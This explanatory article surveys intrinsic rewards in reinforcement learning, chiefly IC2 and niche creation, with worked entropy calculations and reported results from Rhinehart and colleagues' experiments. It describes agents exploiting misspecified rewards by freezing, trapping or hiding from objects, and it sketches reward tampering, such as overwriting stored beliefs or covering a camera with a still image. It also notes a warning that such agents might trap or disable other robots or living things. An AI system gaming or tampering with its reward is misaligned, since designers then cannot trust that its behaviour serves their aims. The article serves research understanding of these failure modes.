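# Intrinsic rewards that an agent can maximise by freezing or trapping what it is meant to explore

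## What an intrinsic reward is, and when stopping an object is a failure

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The reward usually measures progress on an assigned task. The agent's own software computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's observations and beliefs, without reference to an assigned task. Designers use intrinsic rewards to get an agent to explore its surroundings, or to gain control of them, before giving it a task.

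An agent can earn some intrinsic rewards by stopping the object it is meant to explore. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a small simulated room in which a box bounces around, and compared five intrinsic rewards in it. The agent sees through a camera that covers only part of the scene. It can turn, move forwards and backwards and, when it is close to the box, "tag" it, which stops the box for good. Four of the five rewards were high when the agent froze the box. After that, the agent knows where the box is even when it isn't looking, but it learns nothing more about how the box moves. Whether this is a good result depends on what the designer wanted from the agent.

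### Rewards, returns and the reason for intrinsic ones

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, based on what it has seen and done so far. Training runs in episodes, and the world resets after each one. In the box room, an episode lasts 150 steps. The agent receives a reward at each step, and the return is the sum of these rewards over the episode, often discounted so that later rewards count for less.

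Training pushes the policy towards a high return, so it can favour behaviour that earns little reward for some steps but leads to many steps with high reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step for watching the box from a distance. If it chases the box instead, it receives nothing for 20 steps, then 1 per step once the box is frozen. Over 150 steps, watching gives a return of 75 and freezing gives 130. In a 30-step episode, watching would give the higher return, 15 compared with 10.

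Task rewards are often rare. A robot rewarded only when it places an unbroken dish in the rack may act for a very long time without a reward, and until it gets one, training has no basis for favouring one action over another. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) make this point about robotics in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, and add that task rewards are also hard to design. Intrinsic rewards provide more frequent feedback.

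A second reason concerns what the agent retains after exploring. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) propose that the primary function of intrinsic motivation is to build a world model, which predicts the outcomes of actions and can be reused for tasks the agent has hardly practised. They trained agents on 24 intrinsic rewards and then measured how well the resulting models supported ordinary tasks. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, the best agent reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the game's own reward, before any practice directed at that reward.

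Belikov (2026) requires an intrinsic reward to depend only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden properties of the environment (*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*). Moreno-Bote and colleagues instead call a reward intrinsic if it depends on the agent's own policy, and extrinsic if it is a fixed function of states and actions. Belikov's definition is more useful for freezing and trapping, because these behaviours raise the reward by changing what there is to observe.

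### What the agent knows, measured in bits

The agent in the box room works under partial observability, meaning it sees only part of the world at each step. When the box leaves the camera's view, the agent has to rely on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the current state of the world, given everything the agent has seen and done.

As a simpler example, suppose the box is in a row of eight cells. At each step it stays put, moves one cell left or moves one cell right, with equal probability. A move into an end wall leaves it where it is. When the agent sees the box in the fourth cell, it assigns probability 1 to that cell. One step after the agent looks away, it assigns probability 1/3 to each of the third, fourth and fifth cells. After the box has been out of view for a long time, the probability of each cell is very close to 1/8.

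Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. For a distribution p it is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. One certain cell gives 0 bits, three equally likely cells give about 1.58, and eight equally likely cells give 3.

Surprise applies the same logarithm to a single event, as minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what the agent then observed. An observation with probability 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits, and one that the model was certain of has none. If the model's probabilities are right, the average surprise equals the entropy. But surprise depends heavily on what the model is predicting. An agent that stares at a blank wall can predict its next camera image almost perfectly, so its surprise is close to 0, while the entropy of its belief about the box behind it is 3 bits.

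The visitation distribution is the average of the agent's beliefs over the steps of an episode. An outside observer who can see the box's true position can compute the same average from the true states. Suppose the box spends half an episode in the first cell and half in the second, always in full view. Each belief has an entropy of 0 bits, but the visitation distribution has an entropy of 1 bit because the box has been in two places.

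Lastly, the KL divergence measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

The divergence from p to q is zero when the two are equal. If p puts all its probability on the fourth cell and q spreads evenly over all eight, the divergence from p to q is 3 bits. The divergence from q to p is infinite, because p gives zero probability to cells that have nonzero probability under q.

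### Hiding, watching, trapping and freezing

When an agent shares a room with a moving object, four behaviours matter for these rewards: hiding, watching, trapping and freezing. Hiding means staying where the agent cannot observe the object. Watching means keeping the object in view without interfering. Trapping means confining the object to a small space in which it can still move, for instance between the agent's body and a wall. Rhinehart and colleagues give the example of a goat. An agent that loses sight of the goat becomes unsure where it is, and a fence solves that problem. Freezing means stopping the object's motion permanently.

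In the eight-cell world, each behaviour leaves its own signature once it has gone on for long enough.

| Behaviour | Entropy of the belief at each step | Entropy of the visitation distribution | New data on how the box moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 3 bits | 3 bits | None |
| Watching | 0 bits | 3 bits | At every step |
| Trapping in two cells, box in view | 0 bits | 1 bit | Only on motion within the two cells |
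| Freezing | 0 bits, even out of view | 0 bits | None |

(The figure for trapping assumes that the box spends equal time in the two cells.) A reward based only on the current belief is the same for watching and freezing as long as the box stays in view. Freezing has the added advantage that the agent can then look elsewhere without losing reward. A reward that favours a narrow visitation distribution is clearly higher for freezing than for watching. But as the last column shows, freezing, which has the lowest entropies, yields as little new data about motion as hiding does.

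### Success or failure depends on the aim

A reward is misspecified if it is maximised by behaviour that its designer did not want. Judging whether a formula is misspecified therefore requires knowing what the designer wanted.

Rhinehart and colleagues wanted their agents to gain control, so they scored them in the box room partly by the fraction of time for which the box was captured and by how little its true position varied. Their benchmark for near-best performance in that room was a script that used privileged access to the state of the world to find the box and freeze it. By this standard, an agent that freezes the box has succeeded. Part of the inspiration was Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment in which a being tracks gas molecules and uses that information to sort them into one compartment, which gives it the ability to do work.

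They also used a second policy, with its own reward, to look for situations in which the model was inaccurate, and the model learned from both policies' data. If the controlling policy had frozen every box early, the model could still have learned from the second policy's data. An agent that uses one policy for both control and exploration does not have this second source of data.

The same behaviour is a failure for a designer who wants data about how objects move. An agent that freezes the box at step 20 of a 150-step episode sees at most 20 steps of motion, then 130 steps of a box at rest. If the purpose is to learn a reusable world model, as Keller and colleagues propose, most of that episode is wasted, at least once the agent has learned what tagging does.

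*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) makes the complaint exact by comparing policies according to whether the record from one could be used to simulate the record from another, whatever the world is like. Suppose the agent knows what tagging does but not the rule by which the box moves. A long record of watching the box then contains enough to simulate an episode in which the agent freezes it. A record in which the box stops at step 20 may not be enough to simulate watching, because it may fit several rules that predict different motion later. Extending the episode does not help, since the box stays frozen. The paper shows that maximising an intrinsic reward need not produce the most informative experience available, and it constructs examples in which agents that maximise certain novelty, prediction-error and empowerment rewards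 miss evidence that another policy would have gathered.

An agent that freezes the box still learns something. It has to find the box, predict its path well enough to get near it and discover what the tag action does. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that skills acquired this way may carry over to other tasks. If the designer only needs to know where the box is, either watching it or freezing it is enough.

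A designer who wants an agent to gain control may not want it in every setting. The same researchers warn that several robots with rewards of this type in one environment would likely learn to trap or disable one another, and that an agent among living things may learn to trap or destroy them. A designer who was pleased with the frozen box would presumably call these outcomes failures, though the incentive is the same.

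### Exploiting a reward and tampering with it

When a reward meant to encourage exploration leads an agent to freeze the box, the agent is exploiting the reward, even though the reward is calculated correctly from the designer's formula. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking similarly, as behaviour that often optimises the objective exactly as specified and so exposes a mismatch with what the designers intended. The designer has to rewrite the scoring rule if it is at fault, or close the loophole if the problem is in the environment.

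The box room involves both to some degree. Without the tag action, the agent could not freeze the box, but it could still hold the box against a wall with its body, and a reward that favours a narrow visitation distribution would also favour this.

Tampering is a different problem from freezing. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term only for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and expressly excludes the "gaming" of a reward function. An agent can tamper with the function itself, for example by rewriting the program that computes the score, or with the information about the world that reaches the function. In the box room, an agent would be tampering if it overwrote the stored beliefs from which the software computes its reward, or if it covered its camera with a picture of a motionless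 box. Freezing the box involves neither, since the camera works and the box is where the agent believes it to be.

Hiding is closer to the border, because an intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own observations and the agent chooses where to look. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a case on the border. The agent earns reward for the tomato plants it sees as watered, and one cell of the grid alters its observations so that every plant looks watered. It gets the maximum reward by standing in that cell. The paper classifies this as reward gaming, although by Everitt and colleagues' definition it looks more like interference with the input. A hiding agent does not go that far, because it sees the wall accurately and only avoids finding out about the box.

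The distinction between gaming and tampering affects which remedy works. Protecting the reward program and the sensors can stop tampering, but it doesn't remove the incentive to freeze objects, which comes from the reward formula itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) draws the same distinction and argues that a better model of the reward can in principle solve the gaming problems.

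### The families of intrinsic reward

Keller and colleagues sort their 24 rewards into three families. The agent receives curiosity rewards for prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress in its model of the world. It receives entropy rewards for visiting states it has rarely sampled, even where it can already predict what happens there. It receives competency rewards for being able to bring about outcomes that are reliably distinguishable from one another. Keller and colleagues offer these families as a way to organise the rewards, since some algorithms mix the mechanisms and earlier authors have divided the field differently, for instance into rewards for acquiring knowledge and rewards for learning skills.

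Information gain belongs with curiosity and comes in two kinds. State information gain measures how much an observation narrows the agent's belief about where things are now. Model information gain measures how much an observation improves the agent's model of how things behave. An agent that knows the eight-cell box's rule of motion perfectly can still gain state information at each step by seeing where the box went, but it can gain no more model information.

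A novelty bonus, from the entropy family, is larger for states the agent has seen less often. Empowerment, from the competency family, is the largest amount of information the agent's actions can carry into its future observations. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) points out that empowerment draws an agent towards regions it can control, whereas other rewards draw it towards observations that improve its model.

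Rewards for a predictable world conflict with the search for rarely sampled states. A low-surprise reward is high when the agent observes what its model expected. The certainty reward is high when the current belief has low entropy. The niche creation reward is high when the world stays known and unchanged, so that the current belief falls on states that already dominate the visitation distribution. The IC2 (Intrinsic Control via Information Capture) reward is high when the current belief is close to the visitation distribution in KL divergence.

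## What each belief-based reward pays for hiding, watching, trapping and freezing

Rhinehart and colleagues compute their five rewards from the agent's belief at each step. Here q_t is the belief at step t, and q̄ is the average of all beliefs in the episode up to and including that step. Hiding, watching, trapping and freezing change these two distributions in different ways, so we can use simple arithmetic to find which behaviour each reward favours.

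### How the agent forms its belief

An agent with a model of the world updates its belief in two stages. First it predicts, spreading the old belief over the states that could follow. Then it looks, and gives more weight to the states that fit what it sees. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *How to Explore with Belief*, write both stages as one formula:

b_t(s) = O(o|s) · Σ P(s|s′, a) b_{t−1}(s′) / Z.

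Here P(s|s′, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s′ to state s, O(o|s) is the probability of seeing o in state s, and Z is the constant that makes the updated probabilities add up to 1. The sum over all previous states s′ is the predicted belief. Suppose the agent knows that an object is in the fourth cell of a row and that it steps left or right with equal probability. The predicted belief is 1/2 on the third cell and 1/2 on the fifth. If the agent then sees the object in the fifth cell, the updated belief gives that cell probability 1. If the agent is facing a blank wall instead, what it sees is equally likely whichever cell the object is in, so the updated belief is the same as the predicted one.

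Rhinehart and colleagues' agent cannot use this formula directly, because nobody gives it the states or the probabilities. A neural network learns both from camera images. Each state consists of 16 variables with 16 possible values each, so the entropy of a belief can reach 64 bits. The variables encode whatever helps the network reconstruct the image, including the agent's position. The software calculates q̄ by storing every belief of the episode and weighting them equally. It starts again each episode, so at the first step q̄ is the first belief.

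### The formulas

Write E_q[…] for an average over states, weighted by the distribution q. With logarithms to base 2, the rewards at step t are:

- Certainty: E_{q_t}[log q_t], which is −H(q_t).
- Niche creation: E_{q_t}[log q̄].
- IC2: −KL(q_t‖q̄), which is E_{q_t}[log q̄ − log q_t].
- State information gain: the entropy of the predicted belief minus the entropy of the updated belief.
- Niche creation plus information gain: the simple sum of the two.

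The certainty reward depends only on the present and reaches its maximum, 0, when the agent is sure of the current state. The niche creation reward also depends on how common that state has been in the episode so far, so it reaches 0 only if the agent has been sure of the same state throughout. The IC2 reward reaches 0 whenever the current belief matches the average belief, even if both are spread out.

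The entry for information gain uses the drop in entropy, which differs from Rhinehart and colleagues' own equation. They draw one previous state from the old belief, take the model's prediction from that state, and compute the KL divergence from the updated belief to this prediction. If the agent knew the previous state exactly, the expected result equals the drop in entropy, but if the old belief was diffuse, the two can differ greatly. Suppose an agent has no idea which of eight cells an object is in, and observes nothing. Its belief covers all eight cells, but the prediction from any one sampled cell covers two, so with a perfect model the divergence is infinite, while the drop in entropy is 0. The drop in entropy fits the paper's description in words, a measure of how much more certain the belief has become than the prediction, and the calculations below use it.

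The reward also depends on which earlier belief the updated one is compared with. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) trains a game-playing agent with a bonus for the fall in entropy from the last updated belief to the current one. An agent that keeps a moving object in view is certain at both times, so a bonus of this form gives no reward for watching. If the bonus has a fixed weight, its sum over an episode is proportional to the first entropy minus the last, so the agent is rewarded once, for finding the object. Comparing the updated belief with the predicted one instead rewards the agent at every step, because the object's motion keeps creating uncertainty that the next observation removes.

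The information reward that Viteri and colleagues analyse also has an upper limit, but for a different reason. It is a form of model information gain that rewards the agent for learning which of several possible worlds it is in. The answer doesn't change during an episode, so the expected total reward cannot exceed the agent's initial uncertainty. In their example of an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings, the expected total is two bits, however long the agent continues.

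*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) uses a sixth reward, which requires no belief. The agent receives log p(s_t), where p is a simple probability model that the software fits to the states already seen in the episode. The reward is high when the new state resembles the earlier ones. The same state can give different rewards at different times, so the policy also receives the model's parameters as input.

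They assume that the agent sees the full state. When it sees only part of the state, the designer has to choose a substitute for it. Using the belief gives a reward close to niche creation, which Rhinehart and colleagues describe as SMiRL applied to samples from the belief. Using the camera image gives a reward for low surprise in raw observations, and the two rewards can diverge completely. Zamboni and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot that has to cover unknown terrain. If it turns its camera in every direction, its images vary a great deal while its position stays the same.

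### Two identities

Niche creation equals IC2 plus certainty. Adding and subtracting log q_t inside the average gives

E_{q_t}[log q̄] = E_{q_t}[log q̄ − log q_t] + E_{q_t}[log q_t].

IC2 can also be read as niche creation plus the entropy of the current belief, so an agent trained on it receives a bonus for being uncertain. Rhinehart and colleagues included this bonus to encourage the agent to explore and perhaps settle in a broader niche than it would otherwise find, which is why they also call the reward niche expansion.

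The second identity concerns the visitation distribution. Over an episode of T steps, with q̄ now the average over all of them,

H(q̄) = (1/T) Σ H(q_t) + (1/T) Σ KL(q_t‖q̄).

The derivation starts from the entropy of q̄, −Σ q̄(x) log q̄(x). Replacing the first q̄ with the average that defines it gives the average of −E_{q_t}[log q̄], and the first identity splits each of these terms in two. Visitation entropy is therefore the agent's average uncertainty plus the average distance of its beliefs from their mean. The agent can reduce the uncertainty by looking. To reduce the distance as well while remaining certain, it has to keep the world from changing, which is why an objective about beliefs favours interfering with objects.

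By the same derivation, niche creation averages exactly −H(q̄) over the episode if every step uses the final average. The actual reward uses the average up to the current step, which has had less time to spread out, so the total is never lower than −T·H(q̄). If behaviour continues unchanged, the per-step averages of the two versions converge.

An agent that earns a bonus for uncertainty may try to stay uncertain. Zamboni and colleagues ran into this problem while pursuing the opposite aim, which was to get agents to visit as many states as possible. They measured this by the entropy of states sampled from the belief, and pointed out that an agent can raise the score by keeping its belief uncertain. They call this the hallucination problem and counter it by penalising the entropy of the belief. Adding the same penalty to IC2, with a weight of one, turns IC2 back into niche creation.

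### An object on a ring of eight cells

The figures in this example come from an idealised calculation, not an experiment. An object moves on a ring of eight cells, going one cell left or right with equal probability at each step. The agent has a perfect model of this motion and can either see the whole ring or look away. It starts by giving each cell probability 1/8. A hiding agent never looks. A trapped object is in either of two cells with equal probability at each step, regardless of where it was before, and the agent keeps it in view. For surprise, the observation is the object's cell, or a blank if the agent looks away. The values are long-run averages in bits per step and exclude the steps needed to catch the object.

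| Reward | Hide | Watch | Trap | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low surprise in raw observations | 0 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Certainty | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State information gain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −3 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding low surprise in raw observations gives hiding and freezing the same reward, since a blank wall is as repetitive as a motionless object. Hiding is easier because the agent doesn't have to find or catch anything. Where nothing moves to begin with, an agent can earn the full reward by doing nothing. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) notes that in a static maze, any policy that stays still minimises surprise.

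The certainty reward is lower for hiding than for watching, trapping or freezing, which tie. They tie only because the agent can see the whole ring. If there were two rings on opposite sides of the agent and it could see only one at a time, watching one object would leave it unsure about the other, and freezing both would be the only way to be certain of both at every step. Rhinehart and colleagues use this argument for an environment with several moving particles and a small field of view. The certainty reward gives the agent no reason to stop an object whose motion it can predict. If an object moved exactly one cell clockwise at every step, the agent would earn the full certainty reward once it had seen the object, even if the object then went out of view. The niche creation reward would still be −3 because the object would keep visiting all eight cells, so an agent trained on that reward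 would have an incentive to stop the object.

Information gain is 1 bit for watching and trapping, since in both cases the object has two equally likely next positions and the agent sees which one it took. Freezing and hiding give 0 bits. Rhinehart and colleagues write that minimising the entropy of the belief is equivalent to maximising the expected state information gain. This is right for an agent that only chooses where to look, because its choice does not affect the predicted belief, so the two rewards differ only by a constant. It fails once an action changes how unpredictable the world is. Freezing reduces the entropy of the predicted belief to 0, so the agent is still certain but has nothing left to find out. They make a similar point later, warning that an agent seeking information may cause chaotic events that it only partly understands.

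Of the six rewards, only niche creation has freezing as its sole optimum. It gives −3 bits for hiding, because the agent doesn't know where the object is, and −3 bits for watching, because the object keeps moving. Finding the object therefore brings no lasting gain unless the agent also confines it.

IC2 gives freezing and permanent ignorance the same reward. The hiding agent's belief is 1/8 on every cell at every step, so it always equals its own average and the divergence is zero. IC2 does not penalise a belief that never changes, however little the agent knows. For a related reason, Rhinehart and colleagues require the learned model to represent moving objects and their motion even when they are out of view. Otherwise, an agent that never meets such an object could choose not to move.

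Hiding and freezing no longer tie if the agent sees the object once before hiding. The object moves at every step on this ring, so it alternates between even and odd cells. After one sighting, the agent always knows whether the object is on an even or an odd cell, and its belief ends up switching between two sets of four cells. Certainty is then −2 and IC2 is −1, and freezing is better than hiding. If the object sometimes stayed put, the agent would lose track of that too, and the tie would return. Trained IC2 agents found moving objects and stopped them, and in a shooting game they found and shot the monsters, so the optimum of staying ignorant does not predict what training produces. Their beliefs probably never stayed as constant as the one in the example.

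Trapping and freezing score equally on the sum of niche creation and information gain. A trapped object scores −1 bit on niche creation because it visits two cells, and 1 bit on information gain because the agent cannot predict which one comes next. If it alternated strictly between the two cells, the agent could predict it, information gain would fall to 0 and the sum to −1, and freezing would be better. Weighting information gain slightly above one makes trapping the only optimum, and weighting it slightly below one makes freezing the only optimum. No weight makes watching best, because a free object yields the same information gain as a trapped one but scores 2 bits lower on niche creation.

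Watching can score higher when the object moves more randomly. If the object jumped to any of the eight cells with equal probability at each step, watching it would give 3 bits of information gain and −3 bits of niche creation, for a total of 0, the same as freezing. When the object is in view, the sum penalises only the part of its motion that the agent could have predicted from the object's previous position. A designer who adds information gain to protect moving objects from interference therefore protects the most erratic ones most.

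### Why freezing pays late

The long-run values leave out the transition. When the agent freezes the object, the average q̄ still contains every earlier belief, so the niche creation and IC2 rewards recover only gradually, as the agent spends more steps with the frozen object.

Suppose the agent watches for 10 steps, then freezes the object, and suppose the 10 watched steps were spread evenly over the eight cells, 1.25 steps in each. At step t, the frozen cell accounts for t − 10 + 1.25 of the t steps so far, so niche creation is

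log₂[(t − 8.75)/t].

| Step | Niche creation at this step | Average since freezing |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | −2.29 | −2.29 |
| 20 | −0.83 | −1.33 |
| 100 | −0.13 | −0.40 |
| 500 | −0.03 | −0.12 |

(The even spread is a simplification. A real object would probably have spent more of its last 10 steps near the place where it stopped, which would bring the figure at step 20 to about −0.7.)

The reward for continued watching is about −3 per step in the long run. An agent that freezes the object receives about 2.2 bits more than this at step 20 and about 2.9 bits more at step 100. This advantage recurs at every later step and grows slightly, so a longer episode gives the agent more time to make up for the reward it lost during the chase.

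Under niche creation, the agent also gets a higher reward if it freezes the object early. If it watched for 50 steps first, its reward at step 100 would be −0.83 instead of −0.13, because every position in which it saw the object before freezing it stays in the average. Watching first lowers the later reward even if it teaches the agent how the object moves.

Confining an object can also lower the reward at first. Suppose the agent has watched for 20 steps, again spread evenly over the eight cells, and then pushes the object into a ninth cell, a corner where it has never been, and holds it there. The niche creation reward is −4.4 at the first step in the corner, −3.5 at the second and −2.9 at the third, compared with −3 per step for continued watching. The total from confining the object is still lower after five steps (−15.7 against −15) but higher after six. Training on episodes that ended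 before the sixth step in the corner would therefore favour watching.

Rhinehart and colleagues saw such a dip when they plotted the rewards over the first 20 steps of selected episodes in the box room. Niche creation and IC2 fell while the agent moved in to trap the box against a wall, then rose once the box was trapped. They comment that the rewards from the stable arrangement outweigh those from the preparations if the episode is long enough. Freezing the box gave low information gain and high values for the other rewards, as on the ring. When the agent only looked at the box, every reward except certainty stayed fairly low. That included information gain, which on the ring is as high for watching as for trapping. A box crossing an open room may have been easier to predict than one bouncing at close quarters.

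SMiRL relies on the same delay. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter. The first states inside are unfamiliar and bring little reward, but in the long run conditions there vary less than the weather outside. One of their test environments is designed to have the same structure. Enemies chase the agent through a maze that contains a room they cannot enter. The doors leading to that room appear in different places in each episode, so the agent must accept more surprise early on to reach it.

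For IC2, the delay makes capture less rewarding than never looking if the agent starts in complete ignorance. If it hides for 10 steps with a belief of 1/8 on every cell, then finds the object and freezes it at once, its average belief is the same as after 10 evenly spread steps of watching, so the figures in the table above apply again. However, the reward it gives up is now 0 per step instead of −3. By step 100 it has lost 36 bits compared with an agent that never looked. The long-run averages per step still converge, which is the tie on the ring, but the ignorant agent is ahead in any finite episode.

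The value of a late reward to an agent also depends on the discount factor. Rhinehart and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and ran episodes of 100, 150 or 500 steps, depending on the environment. With that discount, a reward 100 steps ahead is worth about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 300 steps ahead about 5%. Lengthening an episode from 20 steps to 100 therefore increases the incentive to freeze considerably, while lengthening it from 300 to 500 hardly changes it.

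## What trained agents did with moving particles, boxes and monsters

On the ring, the agent had a perfect model of the object's motion, and the calculation left out how it would discover the best behaviour. Viteri and colleagues also analyse a reward's best policies directly, to separate which behaviour the reward favours from how hard that behaviour is to learn. A trained agent has to learn its model from camera images and find a rewarding behaviour by trial and error.

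The main evidence comes from a 2021 study in which Rhinehart and colleagues trained agents on each of the five belief-based rewards in four environments with moving objects. Some results closely match what the rewards favour on the ring, but two do not. Niche creation is the only reward that freezing alone maximises on the ring, yet agents trained on it stopped fewer objects than a random policy. Agents trained on IC2, which on the ring rewards permanent ignorance as highly as freezing, ranked first or second at stopping objects in every environment.

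### The training loop

In each round of training, an exploration policy and a control policy first act for 20 episodes each. The software adds all 40 episodes to a growing store and trains the world model on sequences from it. It then improves each policy using only the episodes that policy has just collected. With episodes of 100 steps, a round adds 4,000 steps, so the limit of 10 million steps allows 2,500 rounds.

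The world model is a latent state-space model, where "latent" refers to its learned states, and it consists of three neural networks. At each step, a recurrent network, which carries a memory forward, predicts the next latent state from the last one and the action taken. A second network uses the new camera image to correct the prediction, and a third reconstructs the image from the corrected state. Training adjusts all three so that the reconstructed image resembles the real one and the prediction needs little correction. A model that loses track of a moving object will need a large correction when the object comes back into view.

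The control policy is a small two-layer network that chooses an action from the probabilities in the current belief rather than from the image. Its reward is whichever of the five intrinsic rewards is being tested. Both policies learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes well-rewarded actions more probable but limits how much the policy can change in one update.

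The exploration policy has a different reward, which is high where the model is unreliable. The software keeps seven versions of the prediction network. At each step it samples a latent state from the current belief, computes the log-probability that each version gives to that state, and uses the variance of the seven values as the reward. This approximates model information gain. Unlike a reward for surprise, it is 0 for random movement when all the versions predict the same probabilities. For example, if all seven gave the ring object a probability of 1/2 for each neighbouring cell, the variance would be 0 even though the next move would be unpredictable.

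Only the world model learns from the exploration policy's episodes. The control policy has to find the moving objects through random variation in its own actions, and no method in the comparison had extra help with this. So any control policy that learned to freeze objects discovered that behaviour itself.

The exploration policy probably gave the model good data. A reward of the same kind, based on disagreement among five predictors, was among the best of the 24 that Keller and colleagues compared on 25 simulated control tasks. However, Rhinehart and colleagues report no run without the exploration policy, so it is unclear how much their results depend on it.

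### The environments

TwoRoom is a grid divided by a wall into an empty room and a busy one. In the busy room, coloured particles bounce off the walls but not off one another. The agent can step in four directions, do nothing or tag, which permanently stops the particles within its view and darkens their colour. The small version has 5 by 5 cells and two particles, and the agent sees the 3 by 3 cells around it, at most 36% of the grid. The large version has 15 by 15 cells and five particles, and the agent's view is 5 by 5, at most about 11% of the grid. Each episode lasts 100 steps and starts with the particles at random positions in the busy room.

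OneRoomCapture3D is the box room described in the earlier sections. The agent turns in steps of 20 degrees, and tagging the box changes its colour from yellow to purple.

VizDoom DefendTheCenter comes from a research platform built on the video game Doom. The agent stands in a circular arena, sees part of it and can turn left, turn right or shoot as monsters approach. It cannot walk, and it must choose one of these actions at each of an episode's 500 steps. Shooting a monster is the nearest equivalent to freezing it, although the shot removes the monster instead of leaving it in a known place.

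Rhinehart and colleagues chose or built these environments because the agent sees only part of each one and can affect the things that move in it. In many standard test environments, the agent sees too much for the difference between hiding, watching and freezing to show.

### Measures and comparison policies

The researchers measured control by the fraction of particles locked, the fraction of time the box was captured, and the number of monsters killed by the end of an episode. A box counts as captured if the agent has tagged it or is holding it near a wall. They also measured how much of the objects the agent had in view. For the particles and the box, they computed the entropy of the true positions over the episode, using information that no agent received.

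The experiments compared the belief-based rewards with two existing methods: SMiRL, using the camera image in place of the full state, and a method that estimated the agent's empowerment from an image and used the estimate as a reward. They also included a random policy, which chose every action with equal probability, and an "oracle", which showed roughly the best performance possible. In TwoRoom, as in the box room, the oracle was a script that found and froze the objects. In Doom, it was a network trained by PPO on the game's own score.

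Each method had three training runs with different random seeds. After 5 million steps, the researchers ran 50 episodes per seed, or 150 per method. The table gives the averages, with control first in each cell and visibility second. Visibility is a fraction for the particles and the box, and an average number of monsters in Doom.

| Reward or policy | TwoRoom, small: locked / in view | TwoRoom, large: locked / in view | Box room: captured / in view | Doom: killed / in view |
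|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 0.95 / 0.66 | 0.58 / 0.46 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 28.2 / 0.94 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.0 / 1.16 |
| Niche creation | 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.39 / 0.01 | 10.0 / 0.75 |
| Certainty | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.16 | 7.2 / 0.92 |
| State information gain | 0.00 / 0.55 | 0.26 / 0.23 | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.2 / 1.15 |
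| SMiRL on images | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.46 / 0.20 | 7.6 / 0.89 |
| Empowerment | 0.00 / 0.46 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.49 / 0.22 | 16.2 / 0.86 |
| Random | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.54 / 0.16 | 14.2 / 0.90 |
| Oracle | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.46 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 28.0 / 0.80 |

The random policy locks 61% of the particles in the small version of TwoRoom by accident. One in six of its actions is a tag, so it tags about 17 times per episode, and each tag made with a particle in view stops that particle permanently. Locking half of the particles is therefore not evidence that a trained agent's reward encourages freezing. An agent that locks none must have learned to avoid tagging or to stay away from the particles.

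### Freezing with IC2, trapping with the combined reward

IC2 agents learned to find moving objects and stop them. In the small version of TwoRoom they locked 95% of the particles, close to the oracle's 98%, and in Doom they killed as many monsters as the oracle did. In the box room they typically moved up to the box and tagged it. They kept it in view about two thirds of the time, which fits the idea that an agent doesn't need to watch the box once it is frozen.

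Agents trained on niche creation plus information gain (the combined reward) also approached the box, but tended to pin it near a wall instead of tagging it. The box then bounced between the wall and the agent at every step. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the agents did this because a box that can still move keeps providing information gain. This resembles the result on the ring, where a little extra weight on information gain breaks the tie between trapping and freezing in favour of trapping. A trapping agent has to stay where it is, and these agents had the box in view 88% of the time.

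The entropy of the box's true position was −0.96 for IC2 and −0.06 for the combined reward. (The entropy of a continuous position can be negative, and lower still means a narrower spread.) IC2 agents therefore confined the box more tightly, but they captured it less of the time, 73% compared with 84%. Rhinehart and colleagues attribute the difference partly to tagging and partly to uneven training. Some runs with the combined reward went worse than others, which worsened both of its figures, especially capture, though its capture rate was still higher than IC2's. With three runs per method, one bad run has a large effect on an average.

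In TwoRoom, agents trained on the combined reward did tag particles, locking 92% of them in the small version and 67% in the large one, more than IC2's 58%. This is also consistent with the ring calculation, in which freezing scores as well as trapping and both score better than watching.

The reward traces that Rhinehart and colleagues plotted for the box room suggest why the two kinds of agent could behave differently. Freezing gave little information gain but still earned a high combined reward. While the agent moved in to trap the box, niche creation and IC2 dipped, but information gain and certainty rose because the box was in view and still moving. An agent trained on the combined reward could thus be rewarded for information gain during the approach, when niche creation alone would have given it less reward than before.

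The traces are illustrative examples, not averages. The plots rescale each reward to run from 0 to 1, so they show when each reward rose or fell but not how much information gain contributed to the sum relative to niche creation.

### Watching with information gain

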